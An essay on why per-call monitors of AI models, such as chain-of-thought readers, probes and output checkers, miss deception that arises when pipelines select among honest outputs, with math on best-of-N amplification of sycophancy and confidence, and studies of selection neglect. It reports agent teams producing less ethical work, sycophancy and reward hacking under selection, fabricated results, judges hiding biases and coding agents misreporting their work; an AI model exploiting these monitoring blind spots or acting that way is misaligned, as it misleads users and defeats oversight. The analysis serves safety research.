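# Why per-call monitoring of AI models misses deception that emerges from selection

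## Model calls, selection steps and deception without intent

Many products built on language models run a model several times for one request and show the user a single result. The choice among the runs affects what the user believes, and it can produce a false belief even if every run was honest. The common tools for catching deception in AI models examine the reasoning, internal activations or answer of one run at a time, so they don't examine the choice among runs.

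Suppose a hospital manager gives a data assistant a table of patient records and asks what predicts readmission. The assistant runs thirty analyses, each on a different variable. Each uses the right formula and numbers and describes its result fairly. Twenty-nine show little or no link to readmission, and one shows that patients who go home on a Friday come back more often, with a p-value of 0.04 (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect). The software shows the manager only that one. The result is accurately described, but the manager takes it for a discovery, even though thirty analyses would probably produce at least one like it by chance.

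A *call* is one run of a model on one input, including its reasoning and output. This example has thirty calls. A *pipeline* is the software that makes the calls and turns their outputs into one result. A *candidate* is any output the manager could have seen, and the thirty candidates make up the *pool*. The *selection step* is the code, model or person that decides which candidate the manager sees. Here, it is a line of code that sorts by p-value. The *rejected samples* are the twenty-nine outputs the manager did not see.

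A *selection effect* is a difference between what the pipeline produced and what it shows, caused by the selection step. Sometimes the effect is *biased choice*, where the pool contains false or flattering candidates and the selection step makes them more common among those shown. The Friday case has no false candidates. Its problem is an *undisclosed pool*, because the manager does not know that there were thirty candidates.

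### Where the choosing happens

The selection step is often fixed code, such as a reranker, a program that scores the candidates and sorts them. Drawing N candidates and showing the one with the highest score is called *best-of-N*. *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026) describes an example from software repair, PatchFusion, which applies a deterministic procedure to several candidate patches. The method needs varied candidates, but patches from one model at one setting tend to be similar, so the guide suggests using models from three different companies. This variety helps the repair, but it also gives any selection step more to choose from, which can make the result better or worse.

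In other products, another model call makes the selection. Cursor, a code editor with AI agents, introduced a judge in version 2.2. Once all the parallel agents have finished, the judge evaluates each solution, picks one and adds a comment explaining its choice. The agents have no information about this selection. When a user runs several models on one task, each works in a separate copy of the code and does not see the others' work, according to *Can someone explain what this Use Multiple Models toggle actually does*, a thread on Cursor's forum.

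A person can also make the selection. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can make two to four independent attempts at one prompt and let the user pick one, a feature that *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026) describes as best-of-N for whole coding sessions. The user sees every attempt, so nothing is hidden at that point. But if the user sends a colleague the one they picked without mentioning the others, the colleague, like the hospital manager, sees only the selected version.

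### Monitors that see one call

A *per-call monitor* is any check that judges one call without seeing the other calls or the selection step. Some monitors read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Such a monitor is usually another model, and it looks for signs of a plan to mislead, such as a remark that the user will not notice an error. In the Friday analysis, it would find a few lines about which statistical test to use.

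A *probe* is a small classifier applied to a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing its output. Developers train the probe on activations from honest and dishonest statements, then use it to score new ones. Probes are appealing because a model's activations might still contain evidence of a lie when its written reasoning looks innocent.

The third kind of monitor uses a second model to check each finished output for falsehood, manipulation or harm. The second model has access to roughly the same text as the user. It could recompute the Friday figure and would find it correct. Even with perfect accuracy, all of these monitors would pass all thirty analyses, because no analysis contains a falsehood and no call contains a plan to deceive.

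### Definitions with and without intent

Whether the manager has been deceived depends on whether deception requires intent, and philosophers have mostly held that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This does not require a lie. An academic who books a hotel room as "Dr." in the hope of passing for a rich physician deceives with a true statement, a practice known as paltering. So the accuracy of the Friday sentence does not rule out deception. But no one in this case set out to make the manager believe something untrue. Some philosophers accept that deception can be inadvertent. Others, including Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul, do not, and Carson uses the wider word "mislead" for causing false beliefs with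 or without intent.

Carson also loosens the definition so that a deceiver need not believe the claim is false. Someone who has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, but convinces a traveller that it is, deceives the traveller if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. An operator who sells an analysis pipeline without ever checking whether its findings hold up comes close to this case, but would still have to intend customers to believe the findings.

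Several AI researchers apply the intent-based view to language models. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of loose mental language in research on AI scheming, adds that a deceiver must privately hold an accurate picture of the facts while conveying a false one. No call in the Friday case meets either definition, because each reported its own small result accurately. The accurate picture of the whole exists only in the pool, spread over thirty records, and no single call reads all thirty.

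The intent-based view is also hard to apply in practice, because someone has to establish what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role.

Partly to avoid such questions, Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, defined deception by behaviour, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The definition requires a regular pattern that comes from optimisation for something besides accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user, but the AI system need not literally have beliefs or goals. They argue that, for reducing risk, the relevant question is whether people would call the same pattern deceptive in a human. *When Do Large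 Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also leaves intent out, following researchers on animal behaviour, who have long had to describe deceptive signals without access to the signaller's mind.

Under Park and colleagues' definition, a single lucky result is not deception. A pipeline that sorts results by p-value on every request fits the definition better, because it regularly leaves readers overconfident and optimises for striking results. The definition applies to AI systems, and a pipeline is one, so the pipeline can qualify even though no call inside it would.

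Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, accepts that definition for sorting risks but considers it too coarse to explain why a particular falsehood appeared. In one experiment on selection, two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, received a factual record, such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and a question, such as whether the log had more than five. Shkolnikov measured which answer each model preferred before any choice was made, then had an external random selector choose instead of the model. The selector returned the false answer about 53% of the time, although the models preferred the true one in most cases. Someone who read only the transcripts could have blamed the model for those false answers.

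Shkolnikov concludes that deceitful-looking output does not establish a deceitful mechanism, which is right if deceit requires intent. The result also counts against inferring that a product is truthful because its model is. It is limited, however, because a coin toss will return some false answers but will not favor the ones that readers find persuasive, and the experiment did not include a selector that does.

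US consumer law does not require intent for a practice to be deceptive. Under the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The commission need not show that anyone was misled. A seller's intent is relevant only as evidence on other points, for example that a claim was material. The FTC (2016) restated this test in a later enforcement policy statement.

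Two features of the FTC's 1983 statement fit selection closely. First, an omission can be deceptive even when nothing the seller said is literally misleading, if the words create a reasonable expectation that the missing fact would have corrected. Second, the commission judges an advertisement as a whole, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", whereas a per-call monitor checks each call separately. The FTC also cites a case about selection, in which Litton Industries advertised a survey of service technicians that covered only agencies Litton had authorised. The commission held that a fine-print disclosure did not stop the headline from being deceptive.

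The hospital manager would probably count as misled on this test, because a reasonable reader would take a lone finding as the answer to the question and would act differently after hearing about the other twenty-nine. A statistician who knows that such assistants try dozens of variables might not count as misled. The statement also says that not every omission is deceptive, even when the omitted information would have helped, so a pipeline does not mislead merely by having a pool.

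### Bias, builders and tuned selectors

A sceptic could accept all this and still object to calling it deception. Reporting the best of thirty results is selection bias, which statisticians have long understood, and people don't usually say that a biased sample deceives. On this view, if anyone is deceiving, it is the person who wrote the code that sorts the results by p-value.

That objection is fairly strong for the Friday pipeline. The rule is short, a person wrote it, and anyone trained in statistics could have predicted the result. If the person who wrote it did predict the result and shipped the rule anyway to impress customers, even the traditional definition of deception may apply, with that person as the deceiver and the software as the instrument.

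It works less well once the selector learns. Suppose the developer replaces the sort with a model that predicts which answer users will rate highly. Users rate a clear finding higher than a report that nothing turned up, so the selector comes to favour clear findings, including those that arose by chance. Each call gave an accurate analysis, and the developer wanted to satisfy users, who wanted useful answers. No one intended to mislead the manager about Fridays, and the code may contain no explicit preference for striking results.

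*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives three observable signs that distinguish deception from error: the misleading signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender; it recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time; and controlled interventions show that it changes what receivers believe and do, to the sender's benefit. Random measurement error would fail the first test. A selector tuned on clicks or ratings can pass it, because more appealing outputs are more likely to be selected. In a similar example from the paper, a model's indifference to the truth functions as deception if it consistently makes the model's outputs more engaging and engagement influences which model a company deploys. The paper's formal definition is harder to apply to a pipeline, because it compares the receiver's belief with the sender's,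 and it is unclear what would count as a pipeline's belief.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They asked AI agents to build a news recommender that would pick the fifty articles with the most total views from a dataset that included fake news. Recommenders built by teams of agents drew more views and showed more misinformation than those built by single agents. Single agents usually added hard-coded safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capitals, but teams almost never did. The experimenters had assigned higher expected views to misinformation, in line with earlier research on engagement, so the result shows how such selectors behave given that link but doesn't measure how strong the link is. In one run, though, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation, so a monitor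 on that call would have had something to find.

### The honest company

The same problem can arise in a company without AI. Thirty analysts can each write an honest memo while the marketing office, under orders to forward the most exciting one, misleads every client. American courts have dealt with a related problem about knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), Judge Bownes upheld the bank's conviction for wilfully failing to report thirty-one cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 each, which one customer had made by presenting several smaller cheques at once. Under the "collective knowledge" doctrine, the trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if three employees each knew one part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this allowed a jury to convict a company merely for poor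 internal communication. Bownes replied that large companies divide knowledge into compartments and cannot plead innocence on that ground. But the doctrine does not extend to intent. To find wilfulness, the jury needed either an employee who broke the law wilfully or "flagrant organizational indifference" by the bank. There was also evidence that one employee knew enough on their own. A witness testified that a head teller knew a withdrawal was reportable and let it pass because the man was a good customer, although the jury acquitted that teller and another. For pipelines, the indifference standard is more useful than the collective knowledge doctrine, since it describes an operator who has every rejected sample on file and never looks at them.

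The same reasoning applies to alignment, the effort to make AI behave as its developers and users intend. A language model is a function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. People use it only inside a larger system, which determines what goes into the model, how many times it runs and what happens to the outputs. Good training makes it easier to build an honest system from the model, but the system's behavior also depends on how it is built, so calling the model "aligned" is not enough to predict what the system will do.

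Shen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Across twelve business tasks, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on business goals but worse on ethics than a single agent running the same model. Blinded human raters gave the teams' consultancy proposals an average ethics score of 0.38, against 0.72 for the single agent's. Selection seems to be part of the cause. When some agents refused to take part or raised ethical concerns, the others stopped emailing them, and the final proposal drew on the agents who remained. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on the consultancy tasks and on a hospital treatment task but persisted in full on the news recommender. The gap was mostly absent in OpenAI's models.

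*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that alignment has to be established separately at each level of organisation. It also concedes that none of the studies it reviews showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so flaws in those agents could still explain the failures. The hospital example rules out that explanation, because all thirty analyses are correct by assumption and the manager still forms a false belief about Fridays.

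## How choosing among honest outputs misleads a reader

Selection can mislead more plainly than in the hospital example, by giving the user a worse answer than the model usually produces. Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot to review a business plan that contains a mistaken sales figure. The pipeline produces eight candidates. Seven correct the figure, one praises the plan as it stands, and the scorer ranks the praise highest. This biased choice leaves the mistake in the text the owner reads. Anyone who compared that text with the sales records would find the mistake, but the Friday sentence, which came from an undisclosed pool, would pass such a comparison.

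The two problems need different fixes. If the software reported the other twenty-nine analyses, the manager could see that the Friday result may well be due to chance. Telling the shop owner that there were eight drafts wouldn't correct the sales figure in the plan, so the owner needs a scorer that doesn't reward praise.

### How selection shifts an average

One rule covers every selection step that favours some candidates over others. Give each candidate a weight, w, proportional to its chance of reaching the user. Let g be any property that a number can describe, such as 1 for an answer that flatters the user and 0 for one that does not. Write E[ ] for the average over everything the model might produce for the request. Without selection, the average of g is E[g]. With selection, each candidate counts in proportion to its weight, so the average becomes E[gw]/E[w]. The shift is the difference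 between them:

E[gw]/E[w] − E[g] = (E[gw] − E[g] × E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / E[w]

Cov(g, w), the covariance of g and w, is positive when candidates with more of the property tend to have higher weights, and negative when they tend to have lower ones. Suppose 10% of candidates flatter, and each is three times as likely to be selected as each of the others. The weights are 3 and 1, their average across all candidates is 1.2, and the covariance is 0.18. Dividing 0.18 by 1.2 gives a shift of 0.15, so flattery rises from 10% of what the model produces to 25% of what users see.

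The derivation holds regardless of why the property and the weights are correlated. For example, a developer might reward a warm tone because users like it. If flattering answers are usually warm, the covariance is positive even if nobody considered flattery. But if every candidate corrects the shop owner's figure, g doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero and no scorer can make the result worse.

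This rule is one part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. In biology, w is the number of offspring an organism leaves, g is a trait such as height, and the covariance term gives the change that selection causes in the average trait. A second term covers differences between parents and their offspring. That term is zero if the pipeline shows the user the chosen candidate word for word, but it can be nonzero if another call rewrites the candidate first.

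### The exact form for best-of-N

For best-of-N, the weight has a simple form. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that the shift in the average of g is

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here N is the number of candidates and U is a candidate's rank by score, written as the share of the model's possible outputs that score no higher. A candidate with U = 0.9 scores at least as high as nine in ten of the outputs the model might have produced. A candidate wins if none of its N − 1 rivals scores higher. Each rival scores no higher with probability U, and the draws are independent, so the candidate's chance of winning is U^(N−1), which is the weight w. If scores never tie, which the proof assumes, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of w is 1/N. Dividing w by that average gives N·U^(N−1), which is where the N in front comes from.

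Suppose a chatbot flatters in 10% of its candidate answers and a scorer always ranks flattery highest. Best-of-8 shows an honest answer only if all eight candidates are honest, which happens with probability 0.9^8, or 43%. Users see flattery in the other 57% of cases. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is about 0.059, eight times that is 0.47, and adding the original 0.10 gives 0.57. With twenty candidates, users see flattery in 88% of cases, even though each call still flatters only 10% of the time.

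The same arithmetic can also help the user. If the scorer always ranked flattery last, best-of-8 would show a flattering answer only when all eight candidates were flattering, about once in a hundred million requests. Best-of-N can therefore help or harm the user, depending on whether the scorer ranks flattery low or high.

### Which way real scorers lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured that lean for *sycophancy*, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Their scorers were reward models, which developers train on human comparisons of answers to predict which one people will prefer. They took their questions from an existing test set in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes.

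For each question, the researchers generated 128 responses, half under instructions to support the user and half under instructions to put accuracy first, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the supportive responses had the higher average score. This share was similar across three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so the larger models did not favor supportive responses less often.

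Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reward model's lean predicts the results of best-of-N. They sorted the questions by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction, then ran best-of-N with a separate chatbot. As N grew, the share of sycophantic winners rose on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction.

The researchers acknowledge that the agreeing and correcting answers behind the 30–40% figure may also differ in style, because they wrote different instructions for each group. The reward models may therefore have been responding to an encouraging tone. The best-of-N experiment partly addresses this concern, because the prediction carried over to a different chatbot's answers. It makes little difference to a user who gets a wrong answer whether the reward model scored it highly for its agreement or its tone. A bigger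 uncertainty is whether the figure applies to commercial products, which often use larger, private reward models.

The bias toward agreement begins with the people who compare answers, who may favour a supportive answer or share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the replies. Even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, the resulting reward model does not always score agreement higher on average, because a few agreeing answers that lose very badly can outweigh many narrow wins.

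Developers also use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The covariance rule applies there too, with the weight e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how strongly the training favours higher reward. In the same study, a chatbot trained this way was more sycophantic than the version it started from. But RLHF changes what every call produces, while best-of-N changes only which output the user sees.

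As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false premise. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from raising sycophancy above its starting level. They did not test this penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Detecting agreement is the hard part, because users often imply a belief without stating it and an answer can endorse that belief through framing alone.

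### Why more candidates can help and then harm

A scorer can rank most answers correctly and still give its highest scores to false ones. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are accurate, 28% are clumsy falsehoods that score below the accurate ones, and 2% are polished falsehoods that score above them. A single call gives a false answer 30% of the time. Best-of-3 sampling, which returns the highest-scoring answer of three, lowers that to 8%, because a clumsy falsehood now wins only if all three candidates are clumsy. But larger pools are more likely to contain a polished falsehood, so the rate rises to 15% with eight candidates, 28% with sixteen and 64% with fifty.

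*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this pattern in general, treating best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Depending on how the two sets of scores are distributed, extra candidates may keep improving accuracy or may lead to *reward hacking*, where scores rise as the answers get worse. With bell-shaped distributions, reward hacking can occur when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely, because some of them then land at the very top. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of the opposite reversal, in which mild pressure towards high scores increases flattery but strong pressure reduces it, because a few corrections score extremely well. A developer who tests a scorer with three candidates therefore can't assume it will behave the same way with fifty.

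Selection can also bias stated confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) applies a covariance argument to best-of-N where, among candidates that clear a minimum level, higher reported confidence never lowers the score. Selection then damages calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, even if the scorer makes no random errors. For example, a model that is right 75% of the time might report 60% confidence in some runs and 90% in others. The average is correct, but a selector that favours confidence will nearly always show the 90%.

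### The factor-N limit

Selecting one of N independent candidates can multiply the chance of any kind of output by at most N, whatever the selector. The user can see that kind of output only if at least one of the N calls produces it, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance for a single call. In the flattery example, this limit is 8 × 10% = 80%. The worst possible selector would show the user a flattering output 57% of the time, because some pools contain several flattering candidates and only one can be selected.

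For rare outputs, best-of-N selection can raise the rate to almost N times the single-call rate, but no higher. If a model invents a court case once in 100,000 calls, best-of-8 can show an invented case at most eight times in 100,000 requests. An operator who knows N and the single-call rate can calculate this worst case without knowing anything about the scorer. With a thousand candidates, the limit rises to one request in a hundred, so a rate that looks negligible in single calls may matter in a large pipeline.

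*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also describes this limit, noting that best-of-N can only return something the model produced. The paper quotes a bound by Beirami and colleagues on how far best-of-N can move the distribution of outputs away from the model's own. That distance is at most log N − (N−1)/N, which is about 1.2 for eight candidates and 5.9 for a thousand. The bound grows slowly with N, but it has no ceiling.

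The limit assumes separate draws from the same model. A pipeline that feeds each round's winners into the next round changes what later calls are likely to produce, and a pipeline that reruns the model until a check passes may have no fixed N. The limit also doesn't protect readers from an undisclosed pool, because they can come away with a false belief even if the model never produces a false statement and the limit is therefore zero.

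### One positive result out of twenty

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether a discharge checklist reduces readmissions. An assistant tests this separately on records from twenty hospitals. Each test has a 5% chance of a positive result if the checklist does nothing, and an 80% chance (the test's *power*) if it works. Before seeing any data, a sensible reader gives the checklist a 10% chance of working. The assistant accurately reports one positive result but does not mention the other nineteen tests.

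A reader who thinks there was only one test uses Bayes' rule to compare the two ways a positive result could arise. The probability that the checklist works and the test is positive is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. The probability that the checklist does nothing and the test is still positive is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The reader's belief that the checklist works becomes 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

A reader who knows that the assistant reported the best of twenty tests needs the probability that at least one would be positive. If the checklist works, that is practically certain. If it does nothing, the probability is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The reader's belief that the checklist works is then 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.64), or about 15%. Both readers saw the same true sentence and reasoned correctly from what they knew.

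| Number of tests | Chance of at least one positive if the checklist does nothing | Belief of a reader who knows the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% |
| 2 | 10% | 52% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 15% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

With a hundred tests, the reader is back at the original 10%, because the assistant would almost always have found a positive result to report.

A reader who knows how many tests were run can correct their confidence, but they still lack the evidence the assistant left out. About sixteen of the twenty hospitals should show a positive result if the checklist works, and about one if it does nothing. The reader who settles on 15% is well calibrated, but they would know almost for certain whether the checklist works if they saw all twenty results.

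The fall from 64% to 15% depends on all twenty tests being about the same claim. The assistant in the Friday example instead tested thirty different variables. If the error rates stay the same and each variable separately has a 10% chance of a real link to readmission, a positive result for Fridays is 64% likely to be real however many other variables the assistant tried, because a result about age is no evidence about Fridays.

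In that case, the manager's mistake is assuming a 10% chance that a column has a real link. A lone finding suggests that someone had a reason to look at Fridays, but the assistant was working through every column of a table. If only 1% of such columns have a real link, the same positive result is 14% likely to be real. The other twenty-nine results would have helped the manager estimate that share. Thirty tests would give exactly one positive about 34% of the time if no column had a real link, but about 8% of the time if each had a 10% chance of one.

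A reader who knows the number of tests can also correct a p-value directly. When there are no real effects, the smallest of thirty independent p-values is 0.04 or lower about 71% of the time, so the Friday result is unremarkable. The smallest p-value would be 0.0001 or lower only about 0.3% of the time, so a strong enough result can survive the correction.

### Why informed readers can correct for selection

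Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out how a rational audience should treat selective but truthful reports. The paper models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman may conceal data but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can verify it or the law requires truth in advertising. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer's best policy is extreme scepticism, which means assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

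Suppose every product has a verified grade from 1 to 10 and sellers may keep theirs private. A seller with a 10 will publish it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 publishes too, so that buyers don't assume a lower grade. The same reasoning applies to each grade down the scale, until buyers assume that any silent seller has a 1. Grossman (1981) made a parallel argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* about sellers who know the quality of their goods.

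This theory closely fits an undisclosed pool, except that Milgrom's buyer can tell that data is missing. The manager who reads one sentence about Fridays can't tell that other analyses were left out, and so has no reason to be sceptical. The pressure on sellers to disclose also disappears, since an operator loses no customers by keeping quiet about candidates that customers don't know exist.

### Why readers often do not correct

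People often fail to allow for selection even when they know exactly how it works. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. For each task, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side as the guess, adding others only if needed to bring the total to three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

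Correcting for the hidden numbers was easy. After a guess of "above 100", each hidden number had to be 50, 70 or 90, so it made sense to count it as 70. A control group saw the same visible numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden one, so they had the same information with nothing missing from the screen.

In one task, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, while 50 and 90 stayed hidden. The visible numbers averaged 130, and the true average was 110. The control group's mean estimate was almost exactly 110. The 74 participants who had to account for the hidden numbers themselves gave a mean estimate of 119, nearly halfway to the 130 they would have reached by ignoring those numbers. Across all eight tasks, Enke measured the error on a scale from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for averaging only the visible numbers. The two groups differed by 0.4 to 0.6.

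That average combines very different responses. About half the participants followed a consistent method, and 87% of those either corrected exactly for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. Hardly anyone consistently made a partial correction. A single disclosure on a product might therefore leave some readers with an accurate belief and others with the full error.

Most participants who made the error were capable of correcting for the missing numbers. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers drawn only from above or only from below 100, almost 80% answered correctly. The error was also about as common when the computer hid numbers at random, so misunderstanding selection cannot fully explain it. The error grew when the visible numbers were harder to average, although the hidden ones were just as easy to infer. Enke concludes that many people never think of the missing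 information, especially when the visible information keeps them busy. A long, detailed answer from an AI system would also occupy a reader in this way.

Enke's design also shows how a selection of true statements can flatter someone. The computer showed each participant real numbers, chosen to agree with that participant's first guess. A pipeline that picks the accurate findings closest to what a user already believes would do the same, even if no candidate output contained a false statement.

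Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play senders and receivers to test disclosure theory, which predicts that senders will reveal everything because receivers will be sceptical of silence. Senders could reveal their private information or stay silent. They revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so the predicted full disclosure did not occur. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from the outcomes of others. The bias was worse when the others were more sophisticated.

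The experiments differ on whether practice helps. Jin and colleagues found that people were not sceptical enough without repeated feedback, but they might learn to be with it. In Enke's experiment, six practice tasks made no difference, even though participants learned the true average after each one. Six tasks may be too few for people to work out that the hidden numbers caused their wrong answers. The hospital manager has even less to learn from, since nobody reports back on whether the Friday effect was real.

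None of these experiments used AI outputs, and people may be warier of a chatbot than of numbers in a laboratory. But Enke's participants knew the selection rule and had money at stake, while users of most AI products don't know that there was a pool of candidates. When Enke added a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers that the computer did not show, the average error fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. A note beside an AI answer saying how many candidates there were might also help, though some of Enke's participants still had most of the error after seeing the hint.

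## Why a check on one call at a time cannot detect the choice

Suppose two pipelines use the same model, instructions and settings, and both make eight independent calls for each request. Pipeline A shows the user one of the eight outputs at random, and pipeline B shows the one with the highest score. They differ only in a line of code that runs after the last call has finished.

Suppose a per-call monitor checks all eight calls in each pipeline. The reasoning, activations and answers it inspects come from the same distribution in A and B, because the line of code that differs runs only after the calls have finished. The alarms therefore follow the same distribution too, so even a perfect lie detector would be no better at telling A from B than one that raised alarms at random.

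If every candidate is honest and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest calls, each pipeline will make 80,000 calls over 10,000 requests and set off about 800 alarms. In both pipelines, about 7.7% of requests will have at least one flagged candidate (1 − 0.99^8). An operator with full alarm logs from both, but no record of which candidates users saw, could only guess which pipeline produced which log.

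### Checking only the shown answer

Checking one call takes less compute than checking eight, so an operator may run the monitor only on the candidate the user sees. The choice can then affect the alarm rate. Pipeline A's rate stays at 1%, while pipeline B's depends on where the flagged calls rank by score among the candidates.

| Where the flagged 1% of calls fall by score | Alarm rate in pipeline A | Alarm rate in pipeline B |
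|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all scores | 1% | 1% |
| Evenly across the top half | 1% | 2.0% |
| Evenly across the top tenth | 1% | 5.7% |
| The top hundredth | 1% | 7.7% |
| Evenly across the bottom half | 1% | 0.008% |

These figures use the best-of-N weight from the previous section, N·U^(N−1), which *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives. Selection can raise the rate by at most a factor of N, so the rate cannot exceed 8%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also proves this factor-N limit. The true maximum is 7.7%, because only 7.7% of pools contain a flagged call.

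Without a baseline, an operator who runs only pipeline B and sees alarms on 5.7% of answers can't tell whether the cause is the selector or an oversensitive monitor. Reading the flagged answers would not help, since all of them are honest, and the operator might reasonably raise the alarm threshold. The operator could find the cause by comparing the alarm rate on shown answers with the rate on all eight candidates, but that comparison uses the rest of the pool, so it is no longer a per-call check.

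The flag rate can also fall if the scorer favours polished writing and the monitor tends to flag clumsy writing. Pipeline B will then be flagged less often than pipeline A, even if B's selector picks more misleading answers.

The score used to select a run is sometimes correlated with the property a check flags. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, found that the highest-scoring runs were disproportionately noncompliant. A pipeline that showed only the top-scoring run would therefore show noncompliant work more often than the agents produced it, and a compliance check would flag the shown run more often. The paper recommends auditing runs before ranking them. In the Friday example, however, the selector sorts honest analyses by p-value, and there is no particular reason a low p-value would trigger a lie detector.

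### When one call contains the choice

The two-pipeline argument requires that no call receives another call's output, that the choice is made outside every call, that the model has no information about which pipeline it is in, and that the model stays fixed. If a developer later trains the model on the answers users saw, pipeline B's calls will drift away from pipeline A's. Many products break at least one of these assumptions, and a per-call monitor may then have some evidence of the choice.

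A single call can show the choice when the selector is itself a model call. Cursor's judge, for example, reads every solution before picking one, so the record of that call contains the pool, the choice and a stated reason. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes how The AI Scientist v2, an automated research system, assesses a set of experiments together and picks the most promising. Agent Laboratory, another such system, scores each experiment separately from 0 to 1 and takes the one with the highest score. A monitor on the selecting call in The AI Scientist v2 could see all the candidates, but a monitor on one scoring call in Agent Laboratory would see only one.

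A single agent that tries several versions of its own work also leaves evidence. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, agents selected or restored a version of the code in 206 of 480 runs. They did so in 583 turns and cited earlier feedback in 93% of them. A reader of one of those turns would learn that the agent had tried other things, though not necessarily how many.

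A monitor that sees every candidate can still miss a bias if it trusts the selector's stated reason. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between two answers and explain why. They attached invented labels, such as a date of 1950 to one answer and 2025 to the other, then swapped the labels and asked again. The swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual questions and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing, always towards the newer date. Neither model's explanations mentioned the dates. Two of the six models often mentioned them on factual questions, but their choices still shifted by more than 30 points. These are old models, and newer ones may explain their choices better.

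Later calls may also read earlier ones without choosing among them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes projects in which one agent, the orchestrator, gave tasks to others. These agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the orchestrator, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends monitoring the orchestrator's record because it contains every request the orchestrator sent.

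### When a report misstates the attempts

Some pipelines end with a call that writes up the work. If that call has thirty analyses in its context but reports that there was only one, a per-call monitor can catch the false statement by comparing the report with the context.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 agent reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Of 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, only 3% concerned quantities, such as a report of fourteen pending tasks when there were ten. Most of the others overstated what the work had achieved.

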